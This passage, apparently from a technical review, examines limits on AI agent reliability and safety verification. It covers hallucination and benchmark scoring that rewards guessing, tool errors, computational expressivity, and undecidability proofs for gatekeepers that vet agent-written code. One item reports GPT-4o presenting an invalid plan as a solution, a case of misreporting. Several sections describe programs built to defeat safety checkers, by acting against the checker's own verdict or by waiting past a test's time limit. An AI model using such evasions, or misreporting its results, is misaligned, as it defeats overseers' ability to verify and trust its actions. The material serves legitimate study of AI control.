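| Floor | Further training alone | Abstention | Search |
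|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala; Kalai and colleagues | Lapses if the model's text is no longer calibrated | Lapses if the model declines whenever it lacks the answer | Lapses for facts that the search finds; moves to facts that it does not find |
| Das and Srivastava | Holds if the model still makes claims that were not in its training data | Lapses if the model declines whenever it lacks the answer | Lapses for facts that the search finds; moves to facts that it does not find |

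These distinctions explain an apparent contradiction. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception, because models can abstain. Santosh Vempala contributed to that research, yet Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (November 2026) quotes Vempala as saying, "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset."

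OpenAI's statement is about a system that can decline to answer, while Vempala's is about a model that is calibrated to incomplete data and has to guess. Out of context, Vempala's remark sounds stronger than the theorem, and Kalai and Vempala warn in their paper against taking the result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI does accept a separate limit on accuracy, which it says will never reach 100 per cent, even with search, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

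### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages abstention, even if abstaining would remove the floor. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and models, so their choices favour models that guess.

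A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the effect of declining to answer. The older o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. O4-mini is ahead on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

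Human exams have long used penalties for wrong answers to discourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, a model with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q)L from answering. It should therefore answer only if q is above L/(1 + L), which is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1, 75 per cent for 3 and 90 per cent for 9. Vempala (2025) also recommended this kind of scoring in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the scoring rule, which they call an "open rubric", so that a model can adapt to the stakes. When they told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed far more often and became slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8 against 20.2 per cent.

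They then tested whether such scoring would reward developers for reducing hallucinations. They ran four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026, with and without a simple check in which the model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The table shows average scores per question, without the check and then with it.

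| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

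Under ordinary accuracy scoring, shown in the first column of figures, the check lowers every model's score, although it also reduces wrong answers. It raises every score in the other columns. In the second column, the models were told that wrong answers carry no penalty, so they had no reason to abstain, and the check raised scores by picking the better of the two answers.

Stating the rule helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models remained overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold.

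### How often current models guess wrongly

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The firm reported at the launch that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

Artificial Analysis defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not answer correctly. Leading models differed widely on this measure in autumn 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. A later ranking in its *All evaluations* gives 4 per cent for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

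The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it lacks the answer, not how often its users see a false statement. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 50 per cent. A model that gets 20 right, gets 8 wrong and declines 72 has a rate of only 10 per cent, though it gives almost as many wrong answers. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate in the ranking, at 8 per cent. This fits OpenAI's observation that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. For example, a model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

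Still, rates of 4 per cent show that a trained model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Leading models differ widely, which suggests that the remaining guesses depend more on how developers train and select them than on the statistical floor.

### Errors that tools add

Agents also make mistakes about which tools are available to them. The statistical floor does not explain these mistakes, because the agent's prompt lists the tools.

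*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model correctly says that it lacks the tool a question requires, rather than inventing a tool or misusing an irrelevant one. For each of 296 tools, a language model wrote a question that only that tool could answer, such as one asking the current time in a particular village. The tested model received each question once with no tools and once with only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another language model judged the responses.

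| Version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| After reinforcement learning on tool use, without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| After the same training, with written reasoning before each action | 90.2% | 100% |

Training the model on mathematics problems that involved no tools also raised both rates. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated more with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning itself. But the version that reasoned also learned its task much better, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of more successful training. With no tool, the newer Qwen3-32B failed far less often, at 5.1 per cent with its reasoning mode off and 8.8 per cent with it on. With an irrelevant tool,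 it still failed about half the time.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested whether agents notice that a whole task is impossible. They ran three strong models on tasks from four public benchmarks and recorded which tools every successful run had used. Removing those tools produced 1,036 tasks that should be impossible. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7 per cent were impossible.

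Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to give a stop signal if it was not. On average over the four benchmarks, the share of impossible tasks on which a model wrongly continued ranged from 23.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 73.9 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. Runs that continued and failed used two to five times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as runs that stopped early.

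In these tests, reasoning cut the rate of wrongly continuing by 14.6 percentage points in two mid-sized Qwen3.5 models but raised it from 40.0 to 44.7 per cent in the largest. These results may differ from Yin and colleagues' findings because the models are newer or because they were explicitly told to judge feasibility first.

Splitting the work between a planner and an executor further lowered the rate at which systems wrongly continued. With Qwen3.5-122B as the planner and GPT-OSS-120B as the executor, the rate was 2.6 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent for the planner on its own. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the capabilities a task needs, which exposes the missing ones. A low rate is useful only if the system still attempts feasible tasks, because a system that always stopped would score 0 per cent.

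Some runs that continued may not have been failures in the usual sense. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases in which a model apparently completed an impossible task. In 91, the model gave a final answer without calling any required tool, perhaps because it had memorised the public benchmark. The tests also used fixed sets of tools, whereas an agent with open web access might find another way to do the task.

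Agents make mistakes even when the right tool is available. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) varied how the prompt presented the correct tool for about 1,000 requests. One variation changed the tool's name, for example from "book_flight" to "trip_reservation", but kept its description. The table shows how often four recent models, with their reasoning modes off, called a wrong or non-existent tool.

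| Model | Original name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% |

Qi and colleagues trace the errors to habits from training. When they removed the tool list and asked six older open models the same questions ten times each, the models often settled on the same tool name. The stronger this preference, the more often a model chose wrongly when the actual tool had a different name. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate was 18 per cent for the fifth of requests with the weakest preferences and 79 per cent for the fifth with the strongest.

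Five existing methods reduced such errors with the original tools but increased them with renamed ones, and none lowered the average error rate across all six variations. Qi and colleagues' method detects signs of a conflict in the model's internal activity and then strengthens the model's attention to the current tool list. It lowered the average by 23.6 percentage points.

These tests scored single requests, so they do not show how many mistakes an agent would correct after an error message. The software around a model can reject a call to a nonexistent tool and let the model try again, but it has no equally simple way to catch a call to a real tool that is wrong for the task.

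## Do limits on computation per answer bind an agent that can run code?

A language model can fail to answer a question even when it has all the information it needs, because working out the answer takes too many steps. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that this limits every language model and every agent built around one. In *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, Landymore reports that Vishal Sikka told Wired of agents, "There is no way they can be reliable." But Sikka also told the magazine that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". Most agents now in use have such components.

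### Counting operations

Language models write one token at a time. Most are transformers, neural networks whose attention mechanism compares every token in the input with every other. For N tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, this takes about N²·d operations, whatever the text is about. Sikka and Sikka treat this figure as all the computation available to the model. On their computer, the small open model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra puzzle.

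A prompt of roughly that length could ask for every string of 37 letters made from a and b. There are 2^37 of these, about 137 billion, which exceeds the number of operations. Sikka and Sikka generalise this in their Theorem 1. If a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, then a model or an agent based on it "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also count a correct answer reached by luck as a hallucination. Their proof cites the 1965 time-hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems can be solved within a given time limit but not within a much shorter one.

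The argument has two gaps. First, the budget covers a single token, but a model runs again for every token it writes, so its total work grows with the length of its answer. Second, the time-hierarchy theorem shows that hard problems exist, not that any particular task is one of them. Sikka and Sikka's count does not rule out matrix multiplication, one of their own examples. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices, but a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d, which is well above n³.

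### What one pass can compute, and what written steps add

A better-founded limit applies to the number of steps that must happen in sequence, rather than the total amount of computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. One pass can therefore do a lot of work at once, but only a fixed number of steps that depend on one another. Suppose a prompt lists a long series of swaps among five cups and asks where each cup ends up. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, so a longer list needs a longer chain of steps.

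In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much more a transformer can compute when it writes intermediate tokens before it answers. The table gives their results for an input of n tokens and the earlier result for a single pass. The results about what a transformer cannot compute depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

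| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that simple circuits of fixed depth can solve. It cannot track the five cups through lists of every length. |
| About log n | Little more. It still cannot decide whether one-way links connect two points in a network. |
| About n | Anything that a finite automaton can do, including tracking the cups |
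| About n² | Also decide whether one-way links connect two points |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, meaning those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results come from a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, writing one token per step. Attention lets it look up what it wrote earlier, so its own text serves as memory.

Tasks that take n³ steps are in P, so a suitable transformer can do them if it writes enough intermediate tokens. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, avoid the limit they describe. They argue that each step still does the same bounded amount of computation, but Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows that many bounded steps can add up to a large computation. Sikka and Sikka also argue that real token budgets are far too small for many tasks. This is a fair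 practical objection, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps would usually be intractable. Their proof also uses an idealised form of attention, and it shows that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them.

### Letting another machine do the steps

An agent with a code interpreter can write a program instead of writing out the steps, so the number of tokens it needs depends on the program's length, not its running time. A script of a few lines can track the cups through a file of 100 swaps or 100 million.

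Sikka and Sikka give the example of a salesperson who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities. They write that, without precomputed bounds or approximations, confirming that a proposed route is the shortest means comparing it with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, or about 10^17. But an exact method from 1962 finds the best paths through progressively larger sets of cities and needs about n²·2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities that is about 420 million, less than 1 per cent of the operations that Llama performed on 17 tokens. An agent can write a short program that uses this method and have the answer in seconds or minutes.

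The limit on work per token therefore stops applying to tasks that a program can finish in the time available. For larger tasks, the machine that runs the program sets the limit. Solving the problem for 60 cities with the same method would take about 4 × 10^21 steps, or more than 100,000 years at a billion steps per second. The agent also has to write a correct program, and these theorems don't guarantee that it will.

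For some models, tools remove a limit that no amount of written reasoning can. State space models, such as Mamba, compress everything they read into a memory of fixed size. A model with 10 bits of memory has only 1,024 possible states, but the sums of two three-digit numbers take 1,799 different values, so the model cannot represent each answer with a different state. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that every such model fails once a task has enough possible outputs, however long its chain of thought. A single tool call is not enough to remove this limit, because the model has to store the result in the same memory before it answers.

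Repeated tool calls help because the model can fetch a little, write a little and fetch again. Malach and colleagues trained a Mamba model to add numbers of up to five digits using an external memory, and it could then add 1,000-digit numbers. Ordinary transformers fall outside the paper's theorem because their memory grows with the text, but the theorem does cover transformers that attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens.

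### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence that reasoning models fail once problems get large enough comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which tested them on four puzzles of adjustable size. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The models had to list every move and could not run code.

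Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond some puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

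*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributes the failures to the design of the experiments. The Apple group had scored models as failing River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which has no solution. The longest Hanoi solutions did not fit within the models' output limits, and some models wrote that they were stopping early to keep the answer short. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

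Shojaee and colleagues at Apple later dropped the river-crossing puzzles that had no solution and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. Output limits cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. They replied that they had not allowed tools because they wanted to test the models' own reasoning, much as a teacher has students solve integrals by hand although software could do it.

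Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, reran River Crossing with and without tools. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed on cases such as five pairs with a three-person boat, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, it solved the five-pair puzzle and later one with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. Its first plan for the 20 pairs was wrong, but it found the error by simulating the plan and switched to one that worked. With the same interpreter, GPT-4o also solved the small puzzles, but with 20 pairs it ran a faulty plan and presented the invalid result as a solution. These results come from a handful of conversations, so they show only that such outcomes are possible, not how often they occur.

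Khan and colleagues also suggest that small errors could add up. A model that gets 99.99 per cent of moves right has a 44 per cent chance of a perfect solution with 13 disks. But it would have a 97 per cent chance with eight disks, where the real models were already failing, so their error rate per move must have been much higher.

Software around a model can deal with this kind of error even if the model never writes a program. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They used a separate model call for each move, gave it only the information needed for that move, and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

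pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a single vote per move would usually produce an error within roughly the first hundred moves. With k = 4, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 96 million, and the system solves the whole puzzle about 99 per cent of the time. This works only if errors are mostly independent, and the researchers had to decide in advance what counted as a step.

The Apple results are evidence about models from 2025 working unaided. The expressivity theorems do not imply that a model must fail at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, so the results are not an instance of those theorems. The experiments with tools and voting are more relevant to a deployed agent.

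### Is checking as hard as solving?

Sikka and Sikka also argue that agents cannot, in general, check one another's work. They reason that if a task takes n³ steps, a reliable check needs at least that many. Their own example of matrix multiplication is a counterexample. A method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 checks a claimed product C of the matrices A and B in repeated rounds. Each round multiplies B by a new random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. A round takes about 3n² multiplications and catches a wrong product at least half the time. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion and miss a wrong product less than once in a million times.

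Puzzle solutions are also easy to check. The Apple group's Hanoi simulator checks that each move uses existing pegs, takes the top disk from a peg that has one, and does not put it on a smaller disk. The blog post *Automation and Validation* (2025) points out that an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time can be very valuable to someone who can identify the 10 per cent it gets wrong.

The salesperson's problem is harder to check because it asks for the *shortest* route. Confirming that a route visits all 20 cities and is under 1,000 kilometres long takes 20 additions, but confirming that no other route is shorter takes much more work. Sikka and Sikka's claim about checking is plausible for tasks like this, where a correct answer has no short evidence to confirm it.

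Formal proofs contain the evidence needed to check them. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A program can therefore check a proof in one pass, with work roughly proportional to its length, even though finding the proof may involve a vast number of dead ends. This lets an agent search for proofs with an unreliable model and check them with a small, reliable program. The program confirms only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, so a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses what they meant.

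Coding agents often use a weaker version of this arrangement. In an example from *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), a model suggests a code change, software runs the permitted checks and returns the results, and a fixed rule determines whether the final version is accepted. If the checks are ordinary tests, a change can pass all of them and still be wrong.

### The price of outside memory

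The memory that lets an agent exceed these limits also makes the agent harder to predict. Schuurmans's proof that a model with an outside memory is Turing-complete shows how. Imitating the universal Turing machine takes at most 30 prompts, one for each combination of state and symbol, and Schuurmans only had to verify the model's reply to each. For example, in state A with a 0 on the tape, the correct reply is to keep the 0, move one place to the right and switch to state B.

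The combined system stops when the next instruction in its memory is "halt". Because the machine is universal, no program can tell, for every possible starting content of the memory, whether this will ever happen. Even knowing every reply the model will give provides no general way to predict it. The halting theorem therefore applies to the model with this memory, though it did not apply to the model alone. A follow-up paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), shows that a model can reach the same computational power without a separate memory, using only the text it generates.

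What an agent can compute also depends on how it can use its memory. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) analyses agents that split a task into subtasks, finish the most recent one first and cannot rewrite earlier results. If each task can have only a limited number of subtasks, such an agent is equivalent to a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine that keeps a stack of notes and can read only the top one. An algorithm can decide whether a pushdown automaton can ever reach a given state. An agent that can move freely among its notes and rewrite them is Turing-complete, and a coding agent that edits files is closer to this kind.

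Anyone who wants to prove an agent safe before it runs therefore has a reason to restrict its memory. But Viriyasuthee shows that the restricted, stack-like agents may need exponentially more time on tasks in which many steps reuse the same earlier results.

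## Can an agent be proved safe before it runs?

A coding agent writes programs and then runs them. Its owner might want a checker that reads each program first and rejects any that would do harm, or one that examines the agent itself, which is also a program. A theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 rules out a checker that is right about every program.

### Rice's theorem

Rice proved that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is undecidable. A property concerns behaviour if any two programs that do the same things on every input either both have it or both lack it, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. The theorem covers "never deletes a file" but not "is shorter than 100 lines", which concerns the program's text.

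Rice's theorem is about functions that turn inputs into outputs, but an agent also sends messages and changes databases. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) extends the theorem to agents by counting the record of a program's actions as part of its output.

The proof shows that any checker for such a property could be used to solve the halting problem. Let Z be a program that runs forever without doing anything visible. Suppose that Z has the property, and let Q be a program that lacks it. (If Z lacks the property, the same argument works with the roles swapped.) For any machine M and input w, we can write a program R that silently simulates M on w and, if the simulation stops, does whatever Q does. If M never stops, R behaves like Z and has the property; otherwise it behaves like Q and lacks it. A checker that was always right about R would therefore reveal whether M stops on w.

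*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) counts a program as aligned only if it behaves acceptably on every possible input, so the checker must reject a program that behaves unacceptably on even one.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same idea to harm. They assume, for the sake of argument, that someone can write down, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable set of strategies for keeping a superintelligence from harming humans. Such strategies would need a way to tell which programs do harm. Suppose, then, that a program Harm always finishes and reports correctly whether a given program, run on a given input, harms humans. The argument then runs as follows:

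1. Take any program T and input I, and ask whether T halts on I.
2. Write a program HaltHarm that runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot affect anyone, and then calls a routine that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T halts on I, so it harms humans exactly if T halts.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm with T and I as its input. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.
5. Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

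In their security survey, Shi, Du and colleagues describe another version of this construction, in which an agent deletes the root directory if a simulated machine halts.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and would take in data as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it. By their definition, a containment strategy must stop the machine when it would harm humans and let it act otherwise. A sealed box doesn't qualify, because it blocks harmless actions along with harmful ones. The theorem therefore shows that no program blocks exactly the harmful runs, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

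They also say that a checker will at best have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This is too optimistic if it means a small chance of error on every program. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that uses random numbers and is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program could be converted into one that is always right. The converted checker adds up the probability of each answer over longer and longer runs, and gives the first answer whose total passes one half. No checker is always right, so a low error rate can only be an average over some collection of programs.

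### Why evidence can confirm harm but not safety

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI assistant and applies one of three rules:

- Safety: the program never performs a certain forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same sequence of values whichever of two secret memos it receives. Differences in timing do not count.
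- Response: the program eventually answers every request.

Evidence can confirm any violation of the safety rule. If a program opens the safe after 5,000 steps, the number 5,000 is the evidence, and the gatekeeper can check it by running the program for that many steps.

Compliance, by contrast, cannot always be proved. Consider a program that simulates a machine M and opens the safe if M stops. The program complies with a rule against opening the safe exactly when M never stops. If every compliant program had checkable evidence of its compliance, anyone could run M while searching for that evidence. Either M would stop or the evidence would turn up, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible. Watching the program run does not help, because it could still open the safe at a later step.

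For confidentiality and response, evidence can fully confirm neither compliance nor violations. The table gives the programs that Pérez-Acle uses to prove this.

| Rule | Complies exactly if M never stops | Breaks the rule exactly if M never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Runs M, and publishes the secret if M stops | Publishes 0 at once for one memo. For the other memo, runs M and publishes 0 only if M stops. |
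| Response | On request number n, runs M for n steps. Loops forever if M has stopped by then, and otherwise answers. | Runs M, and answers only if M stops |

In the top-right case, one report contains a 0 and the other is still empty. An observer cannot tell whether the empty report will stay empty, which would be a leak, or will be filled in later.

An oracle for the halting problem could decide whether an ordinary program satisfies the safety rule, but not whether it satisfies the other two. Those need a stronger oracle that decides halting for programs that use a halting oracle.

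Pérez-Acle also gives a short, readable program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds an exception, so it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, but the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program passed all tests of up to a million steps. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

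The example shows that a gatekeeper may have to solve a hard mathematical problem to judge a few lines of code. It does not show that evidence is impossible in this case, because a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would also certify the program. Such code is not especially unusual. A mathematician might ask an agent to search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and send an email if it finds one, and nobody could say beforehand whether the script will ever send the email.

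Evidence can confirm that a program satisfies a rule if and only if a finite record of its visible actions can settle the matter permanently. "Publishes a signed record before acting" is such a rule, since nothing the program does later can undo it. Pérez-Acle suggests writing requirements in this form where possible. This is useful advice, but such requirements cannot replace a rule such as "never opens the safe", because a program that has published its signed record may still open the safe afterwards.

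Every correct rulebook also fails to certify a safe program that is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checker. This program searches for evidence of its own safety that the rulebook would accept, and it opens the safe if it finds any. A correct rulebook can never certify the program, because the program would then find that evidence and open the safe. The search therefore never ends, and the safe stays closed. Pérez-Acle built the program for four simple certifiers, and each time it needed fewer than 950 characters beyond the certifier's own code. It works much like the Gödel_program of Panigrahy and Sharan.

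### What a time limit buys

Most deployed agents have time limits. As with halting, a limit of T steps makes the safety rule decidable, but a checker cannot always save time by reading the code instead of running it. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that obtains its own text, runs the checker on it, and then acts so that the verdict is wrong. If the checker returns "permitted" before the time is up, the program opens the safe, and if it returns "forbidden", the program does nothing. Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is wrong, so a checker that is always right must run for nearly T steps on this program. The program is short, since its length grows only with the number of digits in T.

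Pérez-Acle ran eight gatekeepers against programs written this way, with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated the program for the full budget was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated the program for half the budget and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

In the worst case, reliably checking a program before it runs is not much faster than running it in a sandbox for the whole period. Analysing the code without running it saves time only if the checker is sometimes wrong or sometimes gives no answer.

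Limits on memory help even less. For programs that use m bits of memory, a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2^m steps on some of them, and roughly m bits of memory itself. This is a reason to doubt that a small trusted system could vet a much larger one, at least if its verdicts must be both definite and always correct.

Ordinary programs are much easier to check than these adversaries. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe within a few steps. The table shows how many unsafe programs a short test missed among the longest programs.

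| Length of test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs that the test passed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

The 64-step test missed two programs across all lengths, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. But anyone who knows how long the test lasts can write a program that waits longer.

Longer tests did not eliminate false rejections by the confidentiality test, which still affected up to 0.37 per cent of compliant programs at 4,096 steps. Each wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence for both memos but at different speeds, so one report was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

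### Refusing some safe programs

A gatekeeper can avoid the theorem by not trying to sort every program correctly. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It needs a set A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet both demands if and only if there is a decidable set A that contains O and lies within P. If the gatekeeper may leave a program waiting forever, A need not be decidable, and it is enough that evidence can confirm every member of A. This follows because the programs a gatekeeper admits form such a set, and any method for recognising such a set can serve as the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, O equals P and the impossibility result applies again.

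Several systems already require a proof of safety before a program runs. The verifier for eBPF, a way of adding small programs to the Linux kernel, accepts only programs it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its safety, and the host only has to check it.

The gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on complete sets of tiny machines, using a list that admits only machines that do not contain the forbidden operation. The list admitted no unsafe machines, but it admitted only 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. More careful methods reject fewer safe programs. Across all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions in a simple language, they certified 98.2 per cent for safety and made no mistakes.

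McCann describes the same tradeoff for agents. If an agent can use only a restricted language, a checker may be able to decide every case, but the agent can then express less. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this option for a superintelligence. They argue that working on problems such as epidemics and climate change would require a Turing-complete language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input.

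*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, disputes the claim quoted in its title. It argues that engineers could build even a very capable system so that it does not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

How much a restriction limits an agent's usefulness depends on its job. An agent that books flights can manage with a fixed menu of actions, so it loses little by using a restricted language. A coding agent has to write and run code in ordinary languages, and a strict gatekeeper would probably reject much of its useful work. McCann proposes letting agents compute freely and checking each action they request, which moves the decision from before the run to during it.

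### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI systems that are guaranteed to stop. An ordinary feed-forward neural network passes data through a fixed series of layers, so it performs a fixed number of operations and always finishes. If its inputs are L bits long and a judge function approves or rejects each output, a checker can run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge function to every output. Alignment in this sense is therefore decidable.

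It is also impractical for all but the smallest inputs. A text of 40 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^320 possible values, or about 10^96. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a design that needs less computation: run the judge on each output as it appears, and replace any rejected output with a harmless default. The safety of this design depends on the judge, and they regard writing one as the main difficulty.

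Putting the network in an agent's loop removes the guarantee that it will halt, because the model may never signal that the task is finished. Melo and colleagues restore the guarantee with a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. Even then, if each of 100 tool calls can return any 40-character text, there are more than 10^9,600 possible histories to check. Melo and colleagues also stress that being able to decide whether a system is aligned does not make it aligned.

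A checker can search a neural network for violations without trying every input. Many networks consist of units whose output is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Once the checker fixes which units are above their thresholds, the network is a linear function, which a standard method can search quickly. But n units can be above or below their thresholds in up to 2^n combinations.

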